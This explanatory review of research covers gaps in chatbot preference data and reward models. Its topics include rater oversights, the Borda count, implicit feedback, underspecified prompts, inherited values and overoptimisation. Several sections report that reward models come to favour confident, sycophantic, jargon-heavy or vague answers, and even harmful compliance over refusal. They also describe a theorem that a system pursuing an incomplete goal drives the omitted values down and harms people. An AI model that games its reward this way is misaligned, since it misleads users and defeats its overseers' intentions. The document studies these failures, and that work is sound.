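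| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
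| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

How developers produce the answers strongly affects what they can measure. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers, sampled independently from 21 models, differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps.

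LMArena voters mostly prefer an answer that complies with a harmful request to one that refuses, whereas the worked example assumed that raters always choose the safe answer. The LMArena data therefore give the safety weight the opposite sign from the one most developers want. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the strongest examples of this preference, up to 1,000 pairs in a dataset drawn from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a set of safety questions, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its scores on other abilities barely changed. A small share of the pairs can therefore determine how a reward model scores safety, as the calculation with ten informative pairs would suggest.

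The result for sustainability shows that the answers in a pair can differ on a feature that has no bearing on the request. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that the answers brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, such as in reply to a request for ideas about formal clothes. Such pairs reveal little about how much raters value sustainability where it is relevant, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalize the subject in general.

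The method can't list what is missing from a dataset, because it learns its features from the differences that are present. Someone looking for omissions has to start with a list of things people care about and check which of them appear. The method can also miss rare differences. One of the LMArena features occurs in only 1% of pairs, but that is still a hundred times as common as the safety differences in the worked example, and an autoencoder with 32 features is unlikely to use one for something so rare. On average, the features captured only about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, and on HH-RLHF just 30%. The features correlate with the raters' choices but may not be the reasons for them.

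### Treating a goal as evidence about the cases its author considered

A fitted weight of zero can mean that raters don't care about a feature or that they never had the chance to show whether they do. A system that could tell these cases apart could be careful with features when raters' preferences about them are unknown. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in a related setting, where a designer writes the reward function instead of a model learning it from comparisons.

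In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with those terrains in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalise, and may drive straight through it if it follows the function literally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function if it leads to behaviour she would truly value in the situations she considered:

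P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are likely given the written one. Since Alice's situations contained no lava, she was equally likely to write the same function whether the true reward heavily penalised lava or ignored it. The function she wrote therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. Similarly, pairs of answers that always tie on safety don't reveal the safety weight.

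Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, because if it maximised its average reward over all the possibilities, it would act exactly as if it were certain of the average weights. The researchers therefore had it choose the path that did best under the worst plausible reward. The worst case has to be measured against a reference point, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what Alice wants but can change which path looks safest. In the researchers' preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour that Alice's function produced in the situations she had considered, which makes the robot fall back on what is familiar.

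They tested this on simulated grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. When the robot could directly detect each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed in the test, it headed for a target that both detected. The same ambiguity arises when usefulness and length rise together. The robot still did well when it had only raw sensor readings and no detector for lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot's candidates for the true reward were weighted sums of the raw readings, and it was harder to find sums that matched behaviour planned from the sorted squares.

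A drawback of the method is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold. The method also depends on what the robot considers possible. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, explains that the inference needs a prior, an initial set of beliefs about which true rewards are likely. Another follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as separate pieces of evidence. More environments would help only if the missing hazard appeared in at least one of them.

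For reporting bias, the method's most serious limit is that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer's mistakes as random errors and leave systematic ones to future work. If people regularly fail to specify whatever seems obvious to them, their mistakes are systematic. The method can still handle a hazard that never came up, but it is more doubtful that it works when the designer considered a situation and still left something out.

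### When a system optimises an incomplete goal

A reward model that gives safety zero weight defines an incomplete goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete goal must eventually make people worse off. The proof is based on a mathematical model, and they did not test it experimentally on AI systems.

In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise indefinitely. A machine receives a goal that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others, and it pursues this goal without limit.

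The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, so the state would not be final.

That might be harmless if the minimum were tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Pick any level of human utility, however low. The machine will eventually push utility down to that level or below, at least from time to time, if two things are true:

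- Moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds, since each further gain in the attributes the goal includes is worth less and requires giving up more of the attributes it omits. The theorem holds no matter which attributes the goal includes, as long as it omits at least one.

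Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the mechanism with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. This is a loss because the example supposes that the system started with high diversity and well-being. The loss stops there because reducing diversity below zero would free no more resources, so the example shows the trade-off but not the unlimited harm in the theorem.

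Several of the assumptions fit chatbots only partly. Usefulness and safety compete in instructions for making a poison, but a recipe can be both useful and safe. Developers also stop training at some point and limit how much it changes the chatbot. The theorem covers only goals that ignore an attribute completely, so it doesn't apply to a goal that gives safety a weight of 5 when it should be 10. Where the assumptions hold, more comparisons of the same kind don't fix the omission, and stronger optimisation makes it more harmful.

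Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss in their model. The machine could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, though this is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or people could keep revising the goal to include whatever they currently care about most, which works if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't destroy resources without any benefit.

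### How a tie differs from a speaker's silence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their robot to a listener in Grice's account of conversation, who takes "some" to mean "not all" because the speaker could have said "all" and didn't. In their example, Alice had not thought of lava, so her failure to mention it is not evidence that she doesn't mind it.

When two answers are equally safe, a rater's choice between them cannot show how much the rater values safety, even if the rater cares about it more than anything else and is thinking about it at the time.

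What people leave unsaid can be evidence for anyone who knows how people talk. Larger language models apparently recovered the usual colours of objects partly from such habits. But when two answers are equally safe, every possible safety weight gives the rater's choice the same probability. The comparison should therefore leave a learner's belief about that weight unchanged, however much the learner knows about raters.

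The reason two answers tie on safety may still be informative. If they tie because developers had already trained the model to avoid dangerous advice, a person who knew this could guess that the developers care about safety. Movva and colleagues divide the making of a preference dataset into three stages: someone supplies a prompt, models produce the answers, and a rater chooses between them. The usual training formula fits only the rater's choice and takes the answers as given, so the reward model can't learn from the comparisons what the developers' earlier decisions might reveal about safety.

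## What raters and users leave out of their feedback

A choice between two answers can reveal a preference for a feature only if the answers differ on it. Even then, the feedback may not show what people care about. Raters miss factual errors, and developers seldom record why raters chose as they did. Users give no feedback on many of the answers they like, and people who write prompts leave out requirements they would insist on if asked.

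Only some of what raters and users leave out is reporting bias in the strict sense, where people leave something unsaid because it seems obvious. The rest comes from inattention, the effort of checking, or disagreement between raters. The difference matters because asking people usually reveals what they took for granted, but not errors they never noticed.

### Errors that raters don't notice

Developers often ask raters for one overall judgement of an answer and let them decide what to base it on. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which qualities such a judgement reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether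 each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as making a factual mistake, repeating itself or refusing a reasonable request.

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of the texts. The result therefore doesn't show that raters tolerate harmful content.

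A second experiment suggests that raters missed many of the factual errors, though they may have noticed others and not minded them much. The researchers had models write 1,500 answers, some with hidden instructions to sound more or less confident or to use simpler or more complex language. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

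| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. The researchers' comparison is shaky because they were checking their own hypothesis and, if the sample was split evenly into about 60 answers per style, the difference is only seven or eight answers. The gap between crowd workers and researchers is harder to dismiss, since it appears in every row.

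It also casts some doubt on the first experiment, because crowd workers marked the errors there too. If they missed most of the factual errors, the analysis would understate how much raters object to the errors they notice.

The most likely cause is that checking facts takes effort. The researchers told crowd workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 to check each pair of answers for every kind of error. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. First impressions may also have influenced the workers. When the researchers included answers written for a different request, workers reported more factual errors in them, although the request doesn't affect whether an answer's facts are true.

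These crowd workers overlooked most factual errors despite explicit instructions to report them, so this is mostly not reporting bias in the strict sense. Captioners who never mentioned absent objects did so once someone asked, because they could see what was missing. Still, in almost every case, people who had first been asked to look for errors gave overall scores that matched the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. Perhaps the checklist reminded them of something they normally take for granted, or perhaps they read more carefully.

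A reward model trained on human ratings may learn to value confidence over accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that answers that sounded more assertive tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may also just seem more assertive. Movva and colleagues similarly found that raters for HH-RLHF marked down answers that express uncertainty or deflect. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

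These models all date from 2023. Current models probably make fewer simple mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are likely harder for a hurried rater to spot.

### Choices recorded without their reasons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. The most common example is the rater's identity. A beginner and an expert may want different answers to the same question, but developers usually train one model on their pooled choices. Hidden context also includes lapses of judgement and the standard a rater was applying, such as helpfulness or safety.

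The paper proves that standard preference learning combines such choices by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

The result can differ from what most raters want. The following example uses numbers from one of the paper's proofs. Suppose a programmer asks how to fix a bug. Answer A gives only the corrected code, answer B adds a short explanation, and answer C is a full tutorial.

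| Raters | Share of raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers | 60% | A, B, C |
| Learners | 30% | B, C, A |
| Complete beginners | 10% | C, B, A |

In direct comparisons, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. A majority of raters like A best. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 65% (40% against A and 90% against C), so the reward model gives B the highest score. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these numbers gives A only a 46% chance of beating B.

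This happens because each answer gets a single score, regardless of who is judging. No three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so the best-fitting scores match each answer's average percentage instead. B beats C easily, which raises B's score above A's. Collecting more comparisons would not change the order, but removing C would, because A would then win with 60%. A tutorial that only a tenth of raters like best can therefore determine which of the other two answers the chatbot learns to give.

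*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. It also cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write endlessly many answers and changes as developers collect more data. The proof covers an idealised case and does not show how often real reward models reverse a majority in this way.

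Following the majority would not always be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users would then have slightly less to read, but a few may lose their chance to afford college.

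Choosing between two answers doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one, and researchers have proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Suppose half the users value a paragraph at +3 and the other half at −1, for an average of +1. If the values were +1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1. In both cases, half the users would choose the answer with the paragraph and half the one without it, so the data can't show whether including it does more good than harm.

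The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the experienced programmers in the example pretended to like the tutorial better than the short explanation, B's average would fall from 65% to 35%, and A would come first. Paid raters have little to gain from this, but users who want to influence a product might benefit.

The paper tests the effect of hidden context on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the pairs by the opposite standard, so that a reward model couldn't infer the standard from the prompt. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

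| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard not recorded | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the researchers' remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. The range is wide where the training choices conflict. Judging answers by the low end of the range penalises those that are good by one standard and terrible by another. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and lowered helpfulness by two points. Developers can therefore reduce the damage without knowing which standard each rater used. However, the artificial relabelling probably made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data.

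The causes in this case are disagreement and a record that has no place for reasons. An experienced programmer who picks response A may know exactly why but was not asked. If developers asked for reasons, some raters might leave out the obvious ones, which would be reporting bias in the strict sense.

### Users who don't respond

Paid raters have to choose, but chatbot users can read an answer and move on. Developers can still record what users do, such as copying or sharing an answer, and this feedback is plentiful and costs little to collect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that developers can't treat an uncopied answer as a bad one, because people often read a useful answer without copying it and are more likely to copy some kinds of answer than others. A user may paste a good factual answer into a document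 but has little reason to copy a reply in a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

Let p be the probability that the user likes an answer, and t the probability that they are inclined to copy this kind of answer. If the two are independent for a given answer, the user copies it with probability p × t, so t is in effect a reporting rate. Suppose users like 60% of both factual answers and casual replies, and t is 0.9 for factual answers and 0.1 for casual replies. They will copy 54% of the factual answers and 6% of the casual replies. A reward model trained to treat uncopied answers as disliked would score the casual replies much lower.

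The proposed correction, ImplicitRM, works as follows:

1. Two small neural networks, built on a language model, estimate p and t for every answer.
2. The method counts each copied answer as liked.
3. It splits each uncopied answer between three possibilities. The user may have disliked it and been inclined to act, liked it and not been inclined to act, or neither liked it nor been inclined to act. Their relative weights are (1 − p)t, p(1 − t) and (1 − p)(1 − t).
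4. It trains the first network to predict liking, treating each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked according to these weights. It trains the second network to predict the inclination to act in the same way.
5. It recalculates the weights with the improved estimates and repeats the process.

By this calculation, the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt). For the factual answers above, that is 13%, so not copying one is strong evidence that the user disliked it. For the casual replies it is 57%, only slightly below the 60% the developer would have assumed without any feedback.

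Wang and colleagues prove that the correction removes the bias on average if the estimated weights are right, but getting them right is difficult. A copy rate of 6%, for example, fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.1 just as well as it fits p = 0.1 and t = 0.6. Because p and t are interchangeable in the formulas, researchers cannot tell from the copies alone whether users disliked the answers or merely had no use for a copy. As with word counts, separating the two requires outside information or further assumptions.

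The researchers tested the method on simulated feedback. They converted the explicit ratings in three datasets into likes and dislikes, then hid some of the likes. They measured the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained, where 1 would be perfect.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
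| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods also avoid this. ImplicitRM scores three to five hundredths higher than the best of them. A chatbot trained through RLHF with its reward model gave safe answers to 92.6% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 90.6% for the best alternative and 83.8% when silence counted as dislike.

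These results are weaker evidence about real users. According to the paper, the chance that a simulated user reacted depended on whether the user liked the answer, and the researchers then hid or revealed likes at random. Every liked answer was therefore about equally likely to be copied, but the method is meant for cases where that likelihood varies with the kind of answer. In the tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, the simulated users also liked the answers labelled less harmful, while real people who make harmful requests may well copy the harmful ones. Several of the researchers work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, but the tests use no clicks from its users.

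People stay silent for several reasons, and only one of them, that a correct answer seems unremarkable, is reporting bias in the strict sense. Some people don't copy a casual reply because they have no use for the copy, and others don't bother to press a button. The correction works without distinguishing these reasons because it depends only on how often each kind of answer draws a reaction. Without a correction, a reward model could learn to score surprising answers higher if they draw more reactions than routine correct ones.

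### Requirements missing from prompts

Researchers call a prompt underspecified when it leaves out requirements. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that research on linguistics and communication treats underspecification as a common feature of human language. Underspecification causes more trouble for developers who build products on a language model, because their prompts have to work for thousands of conversations, than for ordinary users, who can ask again.

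*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI travel adviser whose prompt covers tone and budget but doesn't tell the model to mention visas or warn about the weather. To measure how models fill such gaps, the researchers compiled 60 requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They took some from real prompts, had GPT-4o suggest others, and kept those that at least one of three people considered important. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and checked the models' answers against all 20.

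The three models tested, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, often met requirements that the prompt didn't state. In 41.1% of cases, they did so at least 98% of the time. They reached that standard in 70.7% of cases for formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, but in only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as weather warnings. The researchers suspect that developers have already trained models to follow widely shared formatting preferences. Feedback from many people can apparently supply what one prompt omits, as long as the requirement applies in almost every situation.

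These guesses were also unstable. Models' success at meeting a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. After a model update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A developer who had never written that requirement down would probably not have been testing for it.

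This case comes closest of the four to reporting bias in the strict sense. Yang and colleagues write that developers expect a model to fill gaps with common sense, as a person would. But they also describe developers who overlook a requirement or don't care about it. For example, a travel adviser should never suggest dangerous activities, but if it rarely does so, a developer who reads a few sample answers will see no reason to forbid them. The experiment can't show how common each cause is, because the researchers removed the requirements themselves.

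One result suggests that developers are poor judges of what they can leave out of a prompt. The models would have met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts without being told. If developers left out what models already do by default, that figure should be close to zero. What seems obvious to a person evidently differs from what a model does unprompted.

Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, at least for these models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met requirements 98.7% of the time when the prompt contained only one. With 19, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. The researchers got better results with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. For Llama, it shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised accuracy by 3.8% on average, mostly by dropping instructions that the model followed anyway. It therefore makes sense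 to leave the obvious out of prompts, as people do in conversation, but developers have to test which unstated requirements each model meets and retest whenever the model changes.

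## What reward models use in place of missing information

A reward model scores every answer it receives, including answers that differ in ways raters' feedback never covered. In those cases, the score may depend on a tendency the model kept from pretraining, or on a surface feature, such as length or formatting, that happened to be more common in the answers raters chose.

In experiments, reward models built on different language models favour different values even after identical training, and they score jargon and vague claims higher than people do. More comparisons and larger models reduce some of these errors, while optimising hard against a reward model exposes them. The experiments show how reward models fill gaps in general, but none isolates preferences that raters left unstated because they seemed obvious, so they are only indirect evidence about reporting bias.

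### How pretraining settles a score

Developers typically turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the model starts with the weights it learned in earlier training. If the answers being compared never differ on some feature, that feature provides no direct training signal to change those weights.

Training can still change how the model treats that feature, because the same parameters affect many features. Suppose a language model represents politeness and caution similarly. If raters choose the politer answers, the scores of cautious answers may rise too, even though no comparison tested caution. Which features change together depends on pretraining.

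A reward model can use a feature that varies in the dataset in place of the one raters care about. If accurate answers in the dataset are usually longer, the model may rely on length, which is much easier to detect than accuracy.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much pretraining affects reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained every copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models at each size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

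The reward models agreed much less about new answers. When each picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different ones more than half the time, at every model size. Some of those answers may have been equally good. But reward models also scored another model's pick clearly lower than that model did, especially if the two came from different pretraining runs. This is direct evidence that preference data can leave scores undetermined and that pretraining helps settle them.

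### Values inherited from the base model

Changing the whole language model that a reward model is built on has more systematic effects than changing a seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to a question. For a question from earlier research, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

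The researchers extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. They used a word list from psychology that separates agency words, about individual goals (success, freedom), from communion words, about relationships (love, friends). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, so the difference is one of degree. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in the top ten, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

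The same difference appeared in the probabilities the underlying language models gave these words. It was already there after pretraining, so later training can't be its only source.

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data could remove the gap by training their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from a collection called Skywork, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. With a second collection, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome it.

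Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and the gap between them and the other two families remained after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, and it may preserve the model's values too.

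The narrowing suggests that the comparisons contained some information about agency and communion. The researchers didn't measure how often the paired answers differed on these values. If few pairs did, one would expect slow narrowing, and a value on which no pair differed might not move at all. The study also compares the families only with each other, not with people, so it doesn't show which is closer to what people want. It also doesn't show that omissions in the pretraining text caused the difference.

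### When a value and a style always go together

Information can also be missing because a value and a surface feature always occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude either that the patient wants clear explanations or that they want family doctors.

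The benchmark creates this ambiguity on purpose in the examples a model reads, then removes it in the test. The model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. In every choice, the preferred option combines one value with one style, such as avoiding harm with formal language, and the rejected option combines another value with the opposite style, such as justice with informal language. The model then predicts the user's choice with the styles swapped, so that avoiding harm comes with informal language and justice with formal language. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.5.

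The nine models averaged 0.30, so they followed the style 70% of the time. The table also includes results for when the researchers had the models reason step by step or told them to follow the underlying value.

| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
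| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The smaller model followed the value more often in three of the five size comparisons, and larger models scored slightly lower overall. The number of examples made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because every example contains the same coincidence.

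With the standard prompt, the examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that follows the style isn't making a logical error. The benchmark measures which explanation a model adopts by default. The low scores are harder to excuse when the instructions say to follow the value. Models usually picked the right option when told which values the options stood for, so Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models struggle to infer the value from the choices. People predicted the choice correctly 91% of the time in a validation study, but the researchers had told them the user's values, so that figure doesn't show how well people would do on the models' task.

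This evidence comes from a related setting, in which the examples appeared in the models' prompts and nobody trained a reward model on them. Real preference data also rarely tie a value to a style so perfectly. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may have different defaults.

### Surface features that reward models overvalue

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested trained reward models on five features of model-written answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of it, then rewrite that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority judgment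 was used.

On these pairs, people slightly disliked the added features (an average correlation of −0.12 between a feature's presence and their preferences), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Conflict was most frequent for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and least frequent for structure, which people also liked.

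The researchers traced part of this to the training data. All four reward models they tested were trained on the Skywork dataset. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. So small a preference for jargon could easily have another cause, such as experts writing better answers, yet the reward models scored jargon well above what people wanted. Because all four models shared the same training data, the study can't show how much of the excess came from pretraining.

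To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on a mix of ordinary comparisons and counterfactual pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as heavy jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that raters had rejected. The resulting pairs break the link between the feature and the preferred answers.

| Feature | Change in conflict with people |
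|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

Average conflict fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Conflict rose for structure and sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected. The method assumes that the feature is undesirable, and no raters judged the new pairs. Developers also have to name a feature before they can write pairs about it, which is difficult for preferences that everyone takes for granted.

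### More comparisons

The results so far suggest that more comparisons help when some of them separate the features in question. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how quickly reward models improve with more comparisons. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They then had the small models select answers to new prompts and checked those answers with the large model.

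Their mathematical model implies that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far optimisation may move a chatbot's answers from its original ones. If K is large enough not to matter, going from a million comparisons to a billion would raise the improvement by only about 22%.

This form fits the experiments well, explaining 95% to 99% of the variation in the best improvement. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or to its square root fits far worse. The result held when random noise reversed about a third of the choices.

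These conditions are favourable because the large model's scores define what counts as good, so its choices can't reflect a lapse of attention or an unstated standard. Returns diminish this quickly even when the judge leaves nothing out. With human raters, more comparisons would also make the small models better at reproducing the raters' habits, including their tendency to overlook errors.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used human judgements on a much larger scale. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. As the data grew, models of every size improved steadily on tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written ones that miss the point. Only the larger models improved on most of the tests with a correct answer,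 such as mathematics and coding.

More data did not consistently improve results on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues found that their models became more neutral about style as they grew, while the judges in some of these tests favoured longer or richer answers. The flat results may therefore partly reflect the tests' bias towards surface features, but they provide no evidence that 15 million votes taught the models subjective preferences that smaller datasets had missed.

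### Larger reward models

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that larger reward models are better at identifying correct answers. This matters because raters miss many factual errors, and a reward model that can detect accuracy can rely less on length or confidence. But it may not use this ability, since raters' choices may still reward confidence.

The evidence on values is less favourable. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma chat models of various sizes, the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 combinations and generally grew with the size of either model. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that larger models' values are further apart, because the measure also increases when a model concentrates its probability on one word, which larger models may do more. Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement between separately pretrained reward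 models persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, but current models are much larger.

A larger model can represent more features, but extra parameters can't settle how much a feature counts when raters' choices leave that open.

### Stronger optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against a reward model goes too far. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of those pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave them.

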